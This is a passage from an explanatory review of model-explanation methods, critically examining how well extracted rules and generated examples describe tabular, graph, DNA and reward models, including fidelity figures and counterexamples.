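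Those rules came from the original records, relabelled with the network's predictions. In a further experiment, the researchers generated records by drawing a random value for each feature, between its lowest and highest values in the original data, and had the network label them. The new rules were less accurate than the earlier ones on ordinary test records in all nine comparisons, by 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points. The loss is moderate, but the researchers ran this experiment without the preference for short lists, so it does not show that short rules can be obtained without the original data.

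These accuracies also appear to measure agreement with the correct labels rather than with the network. On breast-cancer records with extreme values, networks trained on the middle 80% of the data were right 75.9% of the time on average, and the rules fitted to the relabelled records were right 90.9% of the time. This 15-point difference means the rules and the networks must disagree on at least 15% of those records. Kodavanti and colleagues count the higher accuracy as a strength, but it also means that the rules match the networks less closely, as with Craven and Shavlik's promoter tree.

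### A false rule about credit-card clients

Randomly drawn inputs can produce a much worse description. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*. Their network predicts whether a client will default on a credit-card payment, and their dataset has 23 features for each of 30,000 clients in Taiwan. To imitate an investigator without access to these data, they generated 10,000 random clients, recorded the network's predictions for them and fitted a decision tree.

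The tree first split clients by whether one past monthly payment had exceeded 373,000. If it had, the tree predicted no default, regardless of the client's record of late payments. The tree's predictions matched the network's for 82.7% of the invented clients but only 25.3% of the real ones.

Only 6 of the 30,000 real clients had made such a large payment, but the random sampling produced many invented clients who had. Of the real clients, 29,928 ended up at a single endpoint of the tree, which predicted default. The whole tree predicted "no default" for seven of the real clients.

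The statement about large payments may describe the network correctly, but it applies to almost no clients. Most of the disagreement with the network comes from the other branch, which in effect predicts that everyone else will default. In the published figures, the tree agrees with the network about a quarter of the time. Since the tree predicts default for nearly everyone, the network must predict default for about a quarter of the clients. The rule "nobody defaults" would therefore have had a fidelity of about 75%.

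An investigator without the real data could have calculated only the 82.7%, and could not have told from it that anything was wrong. A larger sample would not have helped, since Marton and colleagues found that fidelity did not improve when they drew more than 10,000 inputs.

Their own method, I-Net, converts a network's weights into a decision tree without sampling inputs. They train many networks on artificial datasets, then train a further network to do the conversion. On eight real datasets, the trees' fidelity averaged 86.2%, compared with 73.2% for the best form of random sampling, although sampling did better on two. For the credit-card network, I-Net's tree predicts default if the client was at least three months late with the previous month's payment. This sounds far more sensible than the rule about large payments, but its fidelity is 75.8%, barely higher than that of "nobody defaults",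 so the figure is little evidence that the tree describes the network.

### Turning internal units into conditions

The methods that fit rules to a model's answers need only its inputs and outputs. Geng and colleagues start from the units inside the network. For each unit in a chosen layer and each class, their program looks for the activity threshold $t$ that best separates the class from the rest. It measures the separation by a quantity called purity:

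$$\text{purity}(t) = \text{share of the class with activity} \ge t \;+\; \text{share of other inputs with activity} < t$$

A unit whose activity reaches the threshold for 90% of the class and stays below it for 80% of the other inputs has a purity of 1.7. The highest possible value is 2, and a unit unrelated to the class gets about 1.

For each class, the program keeps the units with the highest purity and treats each one as a condition that is true when the unit reaches its threshold. It then runs inputs from the class through the network and records which conditions are true for each input. It joins the distinct patterns, such as "the first two true and the third false", with "or" to form one long rule, which a decision-tree algorithm then shortens.

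Geng and colleagues applied this to a language model with about 66 million weights that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules based on the last of its six layers were right 80.58% of the time, compared with 80.59% for the model. These nearly equal accuracies are encouraging but don't prove that the rules and the model agree on each tweet. Readability is the bigger problem, because the shortened rules still contained 114 alternatives, with four to six conditions each on average, and the conditions concerned internal units rather than words.

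The last step is therefore to translate the conditions into terms a person can understand. For the tweets, Geng and colleagues masked particular words, which is another form of deletion, and noted when this made an alternative in the rule false. For sadness, the resulting list of words began with "sad", "depression" and "lost". When used to detect sad tweets, the list had an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for an existing dictionary of emotion words. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.) Much of the performance seems to be lost in the translation, although an F1 score for one class isn't directly comparable with accuracy over four.

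An earlier version of the method showed a similar loss of accuracy on handwritten digits. The network classified 97.64% of the test images correctly, compared with 89.38% for the rules about its units and 83.44% for a version of those rules written in terms of pixels. The rules about units had over 1,600 alternatives per digit on average, which is far too many for a person to read.

For ResNet50, a classifier of photographs, people translated the conditions into words by naming them after the parts of the images that activated the corresponding units. One resulting rule was that a nose, ears and legs indicate an English springer, a breed of dog. The rule fitted all 892 springer images in the count. But most photographs of dogs show a nose, ears and legs, and ResNet50 has to distinguish springers from many other breeds. The conditions on the units may well be specific to springers, but a comparison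 with images of other breeds would have shown that the wording is not.

The names can also vary from one reading to the next. The paper describes condition 1196 in one passage as responding to a garbage truck's surroundings, such as the road and nearby buildings, and in another as responding to the truck's body. This may be a numbering error, but one would also expect such disagreement when people name units by looking at pictures.

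### Descriptions written by a language model

A language model can describe the generated images. Carnemolla and colleagues' DEXTER program searches for the words of an image prompt, then generates 50 images that the classifier assigns to the target class. A language model that accepts images writes a one-sentence caption for each. A second copy of that model receives the class name and the captions, but not the images, and writes a report on what the classifier appears to respond to and whether it is biased.

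Such a report may contain general knowledge about the class instead of facts about the classifier. To test for this, Carnemolla and colleagues took the most prominent visual cue from each of 30 reports and added it to a prompt containing the class name. They generated 100 images from each prompt, with and without the cue. Adding the cue raised the average share of images that the classifier assigned to the class from 64.7% to 81.1%. The share rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for 7 and fell for 3. The largest fall was 17 points, for the class "rifle", where the cue was "individuals in dark clothing".

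The gain is hard to interpret because it also depends on Stable Diffusion, which draws the images. For the class "puck", the classifier recognised none of the 100 images generated without the cue in the prompt, but 79 of those generated with it. The classifier may respond to the cue itself, or the cue may have made Stable Diffusion draw the right kind of puck. In another experiment on the same classes, prompts based on ChatGPT's descriptions scored only 59.9%, lower than prompts with the class name alone, so plausible extra detail isn't enough to explain the average gain. But the test can't show whether the classifier needs the cues, because it only adds them to prompts and never removes them from images.

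Carnemolla and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate faces of people in their twenties from faces of people in their fifties, using data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. The report on the younger class listed the overrepresentation of men last, after skin tone and idealised facial features, neither of which the researchers had deliberately unbalanced. Skin tone may have appeared because the captioning instructions required features of ethnicity and age whenever a picture showed a person. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of men and women, the report on the same class found no significant bias.

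One hundred paid raters gave these reports and those on the older class an average of 4 out of 5 for identifying whether a classifier had gender bias. But the raters already knew whether each classifier had this bias, so their ratings don't show that a reader who didn't know would have picked gender, rather than skin tone or facial features, as the difference that mattered.

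## What has the method recovered from graph classifiers?

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links, called edges, between some of them. In a graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. A motif is a small pattern that recurs in many graphs, such as a ring of six carbon atoms. A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node, which may record the type of atom. Each layer combines a node's list with those of its neighbours, so after three layers the list depends on everything within three steps of the node. The network then merges the lists of all the nodes, usually by averaging, into one list called the graph embedding, and computes the class scores from it.

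Rules are easier to derive from generated graphs than from generated photographs, because an investigator can count a graph's nodes and edges. But graphs are harder to generate, because an edge is either present or absent, so gradient ascent cannot change it gradually.

### Building a graph one edge at a time

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, got round this by training a second network, the generator, to build graphs for a chosen class. It starts from a single node, such as a carbon atom. At each step it adds one edge, either between two existing nodes or from an existing node to a new one. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which actions that earn a high reward become more likely. The reward for a step that produces the graph $G$ is:

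$$R = \left[P_c(G) - \tfrac{1}{\ell}\right] + \lambda_1 \cdot \text{average over completions } G' \text{ of } \left[P_c(G') - \tfrac{1}{\ell}\right] + \lambda_2 R_{\text{rules}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of classes, so the first term is positive when the target class gets more than an even share of the probability. An unfinished graph may score badly even if further steps would turn it into a good one, so the program also completes it ten times and averages the results. The last term penalises graphs that break hand-written rules, for example by giving an atom more bonds than its valency allows. If the total is negative, the program undoes the step.

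Yuan and colleagues first used an artificial dataset, Is_Acyclic, in which the label depends on whether a graph contains a cycle (a closed loop of edges). Their network classified 97.8% of the graphs correctly. All the graphs generated for the "cyclic" class contained cycles and none of those generated for "acyclic" did, so they concluded that the network very likely detects cycles.

The network could also separate these graphs by a simpler rule, the average number of edges per node, without detecting any cycle. Its input for each node was that node's number of edges, and it averages over nodes. In a connected graph, this average is below 2 if there is no cycle and at least 2 if there is one. A graph made of a triangle and two separate pairs of nodes, each pair joined by an edge, would tell the two rules apart, since it has a cycle but an average of only 1.4. XGNN cannot generate such a graph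 because every new edge attaches to the existing graph.

The second dataset, MUTAG, contains molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Graphs generated for "mutagenic" often had carbon rings and NO₂ groups (a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms), which chemists also associate with mutations. Graphs generated for "non-mutagenic" often had chlorine. But when Yuan and colleagues started the search for a "mutagenic" graph from a chlorine atom, it still produced one that the classifier labelled mutagenic.

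They suggest that this may reveal a limitation of the network. More directly, it refutes the proposed rule that chlorine makes the network predict "non-mutagenic". Whether the network is wrong about such graphs depends on the labelling rule, and the question may have no answer because some of the generated graphs may not be real compounds.

### Turning edges into probabilities

Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, returned to gradient ascent. Their objective has two parts:

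$$\max_G \; S_c(G) + \mu \cos\left(\psi(G), \bar\psi_c\right)$$

The first term is the class score. The second is the prior, which uses cosine similarity to compare the generated graph's embedding $\psi(G)$ with $\bar\psi_c$, the average embedding of the training graphs in the class. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and lower otherwise. Computing the prior requires the training data, or at least the average embedding.

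To obtain gradients, Wang and Shen give every possible edge a probability $\theta$ instead of a yes or no. The program adjusts a number $\omega$ that can take any value, with $\theta = 1/(1+e^{-\omega})$. At each step it draws a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 for each edge and computes the edge's strength:

$$\tilde a = \sigma\left(\frac{\omega + \log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon)}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

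An edge with a probability of 0.9 has an $\omega$ of about 2.2. With the paper's setting of $\tau = 0.2$, its strength is 0.999 if $\epsilon$ is 0.3 and 0.02 if $\epsilon$ is 0.05. The strength exceeds one half whenever $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.1, which happens 90% of the time. Most draws are therefore close to 0 or 1, in the right proportions, yet the strength changes smoothly with $\omega$. The network passes messages between every pair of nodes and weights them by how likely the edge is. The method handles node types such as "carbon" the same way, with one probability per type.

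Each step averages the objective over ten such random graphs. At the end, the program draws an ordinary graph by including each edge with its learned probability. These draws can differ, so Wang and Shen report the average class probability over 1,000 of them.

Without a limit on size, the search could keep raising the score by repeating the same pattern. A further penalty discourages this:

$$R_b = \left[\log\left(1 + e^{\,E - B}\right)\right]^2$$

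$E$ is the expected number of edges (the sum of all the probabilities) and $B$ is the intended maximum. If $B$ is 10, a graph with 15 expected edges has a penalty of about 25, and one with 5 has almost none. Other penalties keep the values of $\omega$ small and encourage connected graphs. Wang and Shen tuned the weights separately for each class, and the weight of the size penalty ranged from 1 to 10,000. The generated graph therefore depends on many of their choices as well as on the network.

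### Three artificial datasets

Wang and Shen tested the method on networks trained on datasets whose labelling rules they had written themselves.

| Dataset | What determines the label | Test accuracy | Generated graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclicity | A cycle with all red edges, one with all green edges, or neither | 99.21% | Several cycles of the right colour; no single-coloured cycle for "neither" |
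| Motif | Which of four coloured motifs the graph contains, if any | 99.64% | Two motifs reproduced exactly, two not |
| Shape | Lollipop, wheel, grid, star or none of these | 97.25% | Close to the named shapes, with imperfect wheels and grids |

Each graph in the Motif dataset is made by attaching a small motif to a larger, randomly coloured graph. Four of the five classes correspond to the motifs House, House-X, Complete-4 and Complete-5. In a complete motif, every node has an edge to every other. Each graph in the fifth class, "Others", includes one of these four motifs with a random edge removed.

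The generated graph matched the motif for House and Complete-5 but not for House-X and Complete-4, although the network gave the latter two graphs a probability of 1. Wang and Shen inferred that the network had learned looser rules than those used to label the graphs. For House-X, they proposed that the red and orange nodes each need three neighbours, none of them purple, and that the green and blue nodes each need four neighbours of a different colour.

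Among motifs with exactly one node of each of the five colours, only House-X satisfies the neighbour rule. Motifs that repeat colours or have more nodes can satisfy it in other ways. If the proposal is right, the network should therefore wrongly answer "House-X" for graphs that satisfy the rule but do not contain the motif.

### The nine-motif test

Wang and Shen found nine motifs that satisfy the neighbour rule, including the true one. They attached each to the same 5,000 base graphs, always at the same node, and ran the network on all 45,000 resulting graphs. They did the same with eight motifs for Complete-4, where their proposed rule was that every node needs three neighbours of a different colour.

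| Class | True motif accepted (of 5,000) | False motifs accepted (of 5,000 each) |
|---|---|---|
| House-X | 4,990 | 2,749 to 4,403 (eight motifs) |
| Complete-4 | 5,000 | 2,969 to 3,033 (six motifs); 2 (one motif) |

The prediction succeeded for House-X. A network that was right on 99.64% of ordinary test graphs was wrong on about 66% of the graphs with false House-X motifs. The test accuracy alone gave no reason to expect these mistakes. They do not come from a general tendency to answer "House-X", because the network gave that class an average probability of 0.000 on 1,000 random graphs.

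But satisfying the neighbour rule is not enough for the network to answer "House-X". All 40,000 graphs with a false motif satisfy the rule, and the network rejected about a third of them. The same motif led to "House-X" on some base graphs but not on others, so the rest of the graph matters too. One likely reason is that the network averages over all the nodes, which would give a small motif less weight in a large graph.

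The evidence for Complete-4 is much weaker than Wang and Shen suggest by calling their analysis correct. One motif satisfies the proposed rule perfectly, yet the network rejected it on 4,998 of the 5,000 graphs, so the rule must omit a condition that the motif fails. Comparing this motif with the six that often succeeded could help identify the missing condition.

The published counts imply that the neighbour rule agrees with the network on 69.7% of the House-X test graphs, compared with 41.4% for the rule "contains House-X". On the Complete-4 graphs, the figures are 57.5% and 55.0%. The looser neighbour rule therefore describes the network considerably better on House-X, but only slightly better on Complete-4.

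Even the 69.7% fidelity is limited evidence for the neighbour rule, because all nine motifs satisfy the rule and always predicting House-X would give the same fidelity on these graphs. The appendix gives the full results for both classes, and it also contains no motif that breaks the rule. A vaguer proposal, such as "a dense cluster with roughly these colours", would have passed the same test.

The near misses in the Motif dataset partly fill this gap. Removing any edge from House-X leaves a red, orange, green or blue node with too few neighbours, which always breaks the rule. About one in 20 graphs in the dataset should be a near miss of this kind. The network's error rate across all graphs was only 0.36%, so even if every error was on a near miss, it classified about 93% of them correctly. This supports the part of the rule about the number of neighbours, but the part about colours remains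 untested, because testing it would require motifs with the right edges and the wrong colours.

### Where the NO₂ groups came from

On MUTAG, GNNInterpreter's graph for "mutagenic" contained five NO₂ groups. Wang and Shen then removed the similarity term from the objective and searched again. The new graphs had much higher class scores but no NO₂ groups.

They take this as evidence that the similarity term keeps the search close to real molecules, which seems right. It also means that the NO₂ groups in the original graph are not by themselves evidence about what raises the class score, because the similarity term may have produced them. That term pulls the search towards the average embedding of real mutagenic molecules, which tend to contain more NO₂ groups than non-mutagenic ones.

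A separate experiment gives better evidence. Wang and Shen attached 15 nodes, in five groups of three, to each of 1,000 small random graphs. They varied how many of the groups were NO₂ and used random nodes for the rest, which kept each graph's size constant.

| NO₂ groups | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as mutagenic (of 1,000) | 16 | 35 | 83 | 242 | 604 | 929 |

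Unlike the motif tests, this test includes graphs without the proposed feature, and the network's answers vary with that feature. NO₂ groups clearly make the network more likely to predict "mutagenic". On the graphs in the table, it usually took four groups to get that prediction, which gives a rough threshold.

That threshold probably doesn't apply to real molecules. The average molecule in MUTAG has only about 18 atoms, and four NO₂ groups would take up 12 of them. The network still classifies most real mutagenic molecules correctly, so something else in them, perhaps the carbon skeleton, presumably adds to the score.

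The graph generated for "non-mutagenic" showed no special pattern, yet the network gave it a probability of 1. The network also put about 93% of random graphs in that class. Wang and Shen conclude that "non-mutagenic" is the network's default answer when a graph has too little evidence for the other class.

### An attempt to repeat XGNN's result

Wang and Shen also tried XGNN on Is_Acyclic and could not reproduce the original finding. XGNN never produced a graph with more than two nodes for either class, and the network gave XGNN's "cyclic" graphs an average probability of 0.076 for that class. GNNInterpreter's "cyclic" graphs contained cycles and averaged 0.999.

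Wang and Shen trained their own network because Yuan and colleagues had published the trained weights but not the code needed to load them. The new network reached 100% accuracy, and it merged the nodes by taking the largest value instead of the average. XGNN's failure on this network, even after extensive tuning, suggests that the method is hard to transfer to a new network, but it doesn't show that the original result was wrong.

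XGNN's step-by-step reward may explain part of the problem. A cycle built one edge at a time is incomplete until the last edge, so an accurate network gives every earlier stage a low score for "cyclic". The ten trial completions are meant to compensate, but they help only if some complete a cycle. The low scores would not explain why the acyclic graphs also stopped at two nodes.

### Learning to imitate real graphs

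GNNInterpreter's similarity term can also fail to keep the graphs realistic. *GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025) shows two graphs for the "non-mutagenic" class with probabilities near 100% and embedding similarities above 0.9. One has edges between almost all its nodes, and the other is little more than a chain.

GIN-Graph uses a generator that turns random numbers into a graph in a single step. One part of the training objective rewards graphs that a separate network cannot distinguish from real ones, and another rewards graphs to which the classifier assigns a high probability of the target class. When the important pattern is much smaller than the whole graph, as in the Motif dataset, Yue and colleagues first remove nodes from the real graphs if they seem irrelevant to the prediction.

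With pruning, GIN-Graph generated all four motifs. In the GIN-Graph paper's runs, GNNInterpreter failed on House, House-X and Complete-4, even after 1,000 different settings were tried. The paper could not reproduce all of GNNInterpreter's published results, partly because the original datasets were lost.

Generating the exact House-X motif does not show that the network requires it. Yue and colleagues count the exact motif as a success and GNNInterpreter's different graph as a failure, but House-X is the rule used to label the data, and the network may have learned a looser one. If a network accepts both House-X and looser versions of it, as Wang and Shen's did, then either graph is a correct example of what gets a high score.

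The motif could also have appeared for two other reasons. Pruning left the motifs in the real graphs intact, so the generator could learn to imitate them. Yue and colleagues also used their prior knowledge of the datasets to pick the best graphs for both methods, which favours graphs that match the labelling rule.

They did test how much their network depends on the motif. It classified 99.80% of House-X graphs correctly with the motif in place and none correctly after they removed it. At least part of the motif is therefore necessary for classifying these graphs correctly. Because they removed the whole motif at once, the test cannot show whether the network depends on every edge and colour or only some of them.

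Neither GNNInterpreter nor GIN-Graph produces a written rule, so Yue and colleagues report a validation score instead of fidelity. The score is the geometric mean of the class probability, the embedding similarity and a measure of whether the number of edges per node is typical of the class. For House-X, the ten best graphs averaged 0.934 with GIN-Graph and 0.090 with GNNInterpreter. The score measures realism and confidence, so a graph could score well while suggesting a false rule. The score also conflicts in places with the judgement of Yue and colleagues, who call GIN-Graph's results for two of the Cyclicity classes acceptable although the ten best graphs averaged only 0.007 and 0.004.

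### Rules taken from real graphs

Other researchers derive rules from real graphs, which avoids unrealistic examples and gives a rule that a program can test. *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) first records two things about every node in the training graphs: the shape of its surroundings, out to as many steps as the network has layers, and whether certain numbers in the node's final list exceed thresholds that a decision tree has selected. Each distinct combination becomes a condition, which a graph meets if at least one of its nodes has that combination.

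A second decision tree then predicts the network's answer from these conditions. Further trees translate the conditions into node features, such as the type of atom. In a small illustration, the final rule is that a graph belongs to class 1 if some node has exactly two edges.

Geng and colleagues measure fidelity with the finished rules on test graphs, and they criticise earlier work for measuring it on internal symbols that users never see. One earlier method, GraphTrail, had a reported fidelity of 66% on the Mutagenicity dataset of molecules, but none of the molecular fragments in its rules was chemically valid. Geng and colleagues also weight the classes equally, so that a rule like "always no" cannot score well just because one class is common. On another set of molecules, GraphTrail scored exactly 50%, the same as a rule that always gives the same answer when there are two classes.

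*Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2026) presents TreeX, a method meant to reproduce the network's class scores as well as its answers. TreeX groups similar pieces of real graphs into concepts and combines these into rules, such as "concept 1 or 2 is present, and concept 3 is absent". Each rule has its own list of numbers. TreeX adds up the lists for the rules that apply to a graph, using learned weights, and feeds the total into the last part of the original network.

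| Dataset | LogicXGNN fidelity | TreeX fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes (artificial) | 82.7% ± 0.6 | 89.0% ± 4.6 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 81.4% ± 2.1 | 80.4% ± 8.4 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 73.8% ± 2.3 | 74.2% ± 2.2 |

On the two molecular datasets, the variation between runs, shown after the ± signs, is larger than the difference between the methods. Lu and colleagues also copied the LogicXGNN figures from its paper, and their own formula counts every graph equally instead of weighting the classes. The table is better evidence that both methods fail to reproduce between a tenth and a quarter of the network's answers than that one method is superior. On five further datasets, LogicXGNN's fidelity ranged from 59.7% to 87.4%.

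BAMultiShapes labels graphs by whether they contain at least two of three motifs (a house, a wheel and a grid). Geng and colleagues report that LogicXGNN recovers the complete rule when its decision tree is ten levels deep, but its fidelity on the dataset was only 82.7%. Either the network does not quite follow the labelling rule or the recovered conditions do not identify the motifs reliably.

TreeX offers some evidence that conditions about absence matter. Lu and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which some classes depend on a pattern being missing. Agreement between TreeX's probabilities and the network's fell from 92.3% to 71.6% when the rules could not refer to absence. Removing individual rules also lowered the predicted class's score, but that score comes from TreeX's reconstruction, a weighted combination of those same rules. The drop shows which rules matter in the reconstruction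 but does not establish whether the original network computes anything like them.

### Rules in plain language

*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that classify single nodes in one large graph, such as users of a website. For each class, the method selects a few representative nodes whose embeddings are among the nearest neighbours of many others. For each representative, a language model receives summaries of similar and dissimilar nodes and writes a short program that separates the two groups. The language model then revises the program using cases where the program's answer differs from the network's, and translates the result into English.

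The rules' fidelity ranged from 78% to 93% on eight datasets. Armgaan and colleagues also turned GNNInterpreter's generated graphs into rules, by assigning a node to a class if its surroundings contained one of the graphs generated for that class. Fidelity was between 47% and 50% on the three datasets where this was possible. The comparison puts GNNInterpreter at a disadvantage, because it was designed for whole graphs and real data rarely contains an exact copy of a generated graph. It shows that a generated example makes a poor rule if nobody generalises from it. Normally a person would generalise from the example, as Wang and Shen did with House-X.

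One recovered rule differed from the labelling rule. In a dataset of active and inactive users, inactive users are mostly linked to active ones, but the recovered rule described them as linked to other inactive users. Armgaan and colleagues looked at the network's predictions around some of these users and found that it had labelled their neighbours inactive too. The rule therefore described the network's behaviour correctly even though it was wrong about the users, and it helped to explain why the network's "inactive" predictions were often mistaken.

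Its 92% fidelity on that dataset should be interpreted with caution, though. The summaries given to the language model include the classes that the network predicts for a node's neighbours, so a rule can use the network's own predictions as conditions. Applying such a rule to a new user would require first running the network on that user's neighbours.

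## What has it recovered from models of DNA and text?

Like the edges of a graph, the letters of a DNA sequence (A, C, G and T) can't change by small amounts, so gradient ascent doesn't work on them directly. The same is true of text, because a language model reads it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A token such as "good" can be replaced with "bad", but it can't be changed gradually from one to the other.

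Researchers work around this by giving the letters in-between values during the search, by swapping tokens and keeping the swaps that raise the score, or by scoring every possible sequence. Scoring every sequence finds the true maximum but works only for very short sequences, because there are 4,096 DNA sequences of six letters but about $6 \times 10^{60}$ of 101 letters.

### Relaxing the letters of DNA

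Proteins called transcription factors attach to DNA and help switch genes on and off. Each tends to attach at a particular short pattern of letters, called a motif. A motif grammar specifies which motifs a stretch of DNA needs, in what order and how far apart. A rule recovered from a DNA model may be a single motif or a grammar.

A network for DNA usually receives each letter as four numbers, with A as (1, 0, 0, 0) and G as (0, 0, 1, 0). A relaxed search ignores the restriction to ones and zeros and adjusts the numbers by gradient ascent. Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Motif Dashboard*, did this for networks that predict whether a transcription factor attaches to a 101-letter sequence. They called the method class optimisation and penalised large values, as Simonyan and colleagues had done for photographs.

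One study trained a separate network for each of 108 datasets and compared the generated sequences with JASPAR, a database of known transcription factor motifs. JASPAR covered the factors in 57 of the datasets. Convolutional networks, which scan a sequence for short local patterns, produced matches for 19 of the 57. Recurrent networks, which read the sequence letter by letter, produced matches for 11, and networks combining the two produced matches for 13.

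The combined network was the most accurate of the three, although it produced fewer matches than the convolutional one. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that it also uses relationships between motifs, which a comparison with single motifs would miss. The search may also work less well on networks with a recurrent part. A missing match is therefore weak evidence that a network has not learned the motif.

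*Predicting enhancers with deep convolutional neural networks* objects to the method because the network learned from ones and zeros but the search uses other values. As an invented example, suppose a network's score depends on one position and equals $4ag$, where $a$ and $g$ are the numbers for A and G. Every real letter scores 0 because at least one of the two numbers is zero. But a search that allows any fractions adding up to one finds $a = g = 0.5$, which scores 1. To rule out such an artefact, an investigator has to convert the result into letters and run the network on it again.

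A generated sequence can also leave the grammar unclear. In *Predicting gene regulatory regions with a convolutional neural network*, activation maximisation on a DNA model produced patterns repeated at random along the sequence. The repeats suggest which pattern raises the score, but not how many copies are needed or whether their spacing matters.

### Inserting a motif into random sequences

Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, start from a proposed motif and measure how much it changes the model's output. They first make many background sequences that resemble the data but share no consistent pattern, for instance by shuffling the letters of real sequences. The network scores each background. They then overwrite a few letters of each one with the motif, always at the same position, and the network scores it again. The motif's global importance is the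 average change:

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[f(x_n^{\text{with motif}}) - f(x_n)\right]$$

For example, suppose three backgrounds score 0.1, 0.4 and −0.2 without the motif, and 1.3, 1.2 and 0.8 with it. The changes are 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, so the global importance is their average, 1.0. Any one background may contain letters that strengthen or weaken the motif's effect, and averaging over many backgrounds reduces the influence of those letters.

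Koo and colleagues did a case study on RNA, a relative of DNA that has the letter U in place of T. They trained a separate network on each of 244 laboratory experiments that measured how strongly a protein attaches to many RNA sequences. They used 1,000 backgrounds of 41 letters each.

For a protein called RBFOX1, every possible six-letter sequence was inserted into the middle of the backgrounds. UGCAUG, the motif that earlier experiments had found, had the highest global importance. Its letters were then changed one at a time, and the resulting changes in global importance correlated with laboratory measurements of how much the same mutations weaken the protein's attachment. This supports the motif as a description of both the network and the protein, though only the insertions test the network directly.

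They then tested how the number and spacing of motif copies affected the score. Inserting one, two and three copies of UGCAUG raised the score by roughly equal steps, so the network adds up the effects of separate copies. Two copies very close together raised it less than two copies farther apart. Each copy of a weaker version of the motif, AGAAUG, also raised the score, which explains why some sequences without a perfect UGCAUG scored highly.

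Another protein, VTS1, attaches to its motif mainly when the motif lies in the loop formed where the RNA strand folds back on itself. To test whether a network had learned this, Koo and colleagues designed background sequences whose letters would pair up into such a fold. The motif raised the network's score more in the loop than in the paired part. They also inserted the motif at the same two positions in random sequences without the fold, to check that position alone did not explain the difference. The network had received no information about folding, so it must have learned some sign of it from the letters.

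The method also showed that extra Gs and Cs near one end of the sequence raised the score in nearly all the experiments. Koo and colleagues do not know why, but point out that several steps in the laboratory procedure could have caused it. If so, the pattern is a shortcut that has nothing to do with the protein. A comparison with known motifs would not have revealed it, because the networks had also learned the motifs.

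The results depend on suitable backgrounds. Random inputs, for example, led to the false rule about credit-card clients. Koo and colleagues got similar results with several kinds of background, but the RNA sequences in their data were diverse by design, so random sequences resembled them closely. The choice of background probably matters more for natural DNA. *TSPTFBS 2.0*, which applies the method to plant transcription factors, uses 1,000 DNA sequences from the negative class as backgrounds and inserts each motif at five positions.

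### Synthetic promoters with a known grammar

In *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) tested five DNA language models on sequences with a known grammar. These models are trained to predict the letters of genomes, not to classify sequences, and they score a sequence by the probability they assign to it.

The grammar comes from the bacterium *E. coli*. Its promoters, the sites where the cell starts copying a gene, have two short motifs, TTGACA and TATAAT, about 17 letters apart. A mutation that weakens the second motif does less harm if the promoter also has a stretch rich in A and T before the first motif, or the letters TGT just before the second. These extra sequences help only in those positions.

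The researchers built 100 synthetic promoters with a weakened second motif and 100 more that also had both additions, then compared the two sets in pairs. HyenaDNA did best, scoring the promoter with the additions higher in 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. From this figure alone, one might conclude that the model had learned part of the grammar.

But Cheng and Zhang also made promoters with the A- and T-rich stretch in the wrong place. HyenaDNA scored the correct version higher in only 48% of pairs, and the five models ranged from 40% to 52%. A simple scoring program that looked for the motifs anywhere, but required the right order and spacing, reached 92%, so the test can be passed.

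They propose that the models follow a much simpler rule, in which more As and Ts mean a higher score. In the three models with reported results for this test, the score rose steadily as they increased the share of A and T in the background from 30% to 80% without changing the motifs. This is good evidence that the share of A and T matters, but the models probably learned more than this rule. HyenaDNA and another model, Caduceus, on average scored promoters with a weakened motif higher than intact ones. Weakening the motif replaced an A with a G, which should lower the score under the simple rule.

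Such tests are becoming easier to set up. The software package *inMOTIFin* (2025) inserts motifs into real or random DNA according to a grammar the user chooses.

### Scoring every token with a reward model

A reward model takes a question and a response and returns a single number rating the response. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, then use its scores to train chatbots. Researchers can maximise its output in the same way as a class score, even though the model has no classes.

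In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched for the single tokens that ten public reward models score highest and lowest as responses to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They ran each model on every token in its vocabulary, which is about 128,000 tokens for some models and 256,000 for others. The search uses no gradient or prior, so neither can have produced the result.

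Two reward models from the same developer ranked tokens quite differently. In the first, the top tokens were forms of "love", followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope", and the lowest were mostly slurs and words for violence. In the second, "freedom" came first, and the lowest tokens were mostly fragments of computer code. A rule recovered from one reward model may therefore fail for another, even if both do well on the same benchmark.

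The model that favoured "freedom" ranked the token "homosexuals" second-lowest. Christian and colleagues suggest that the training data mention such groups mostly in responses that people rejected. They could not check this, because the developers had documented the data poorly.

Changing the question helps to interpret such low scores. In one model, the word "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring short responses to both the original question and "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?" If the model only treated the group as the opposite of great, naming it should have scored highly on the second question. The low scores on both fit a rule that lowers the score whenever the group is mentioned, although the responses also contained fragments of code, which scored badly by themselves.

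The paper also reports that common words score higher than rare ones. For the "best" question, this was true of all ten models. After the researchers accounted for how positive each word is, it was still true of only two models for "best", but of eight for "worst". Word frequency seems to matter, but for "best", much of its apparent effect may come from common words being more pleasant.

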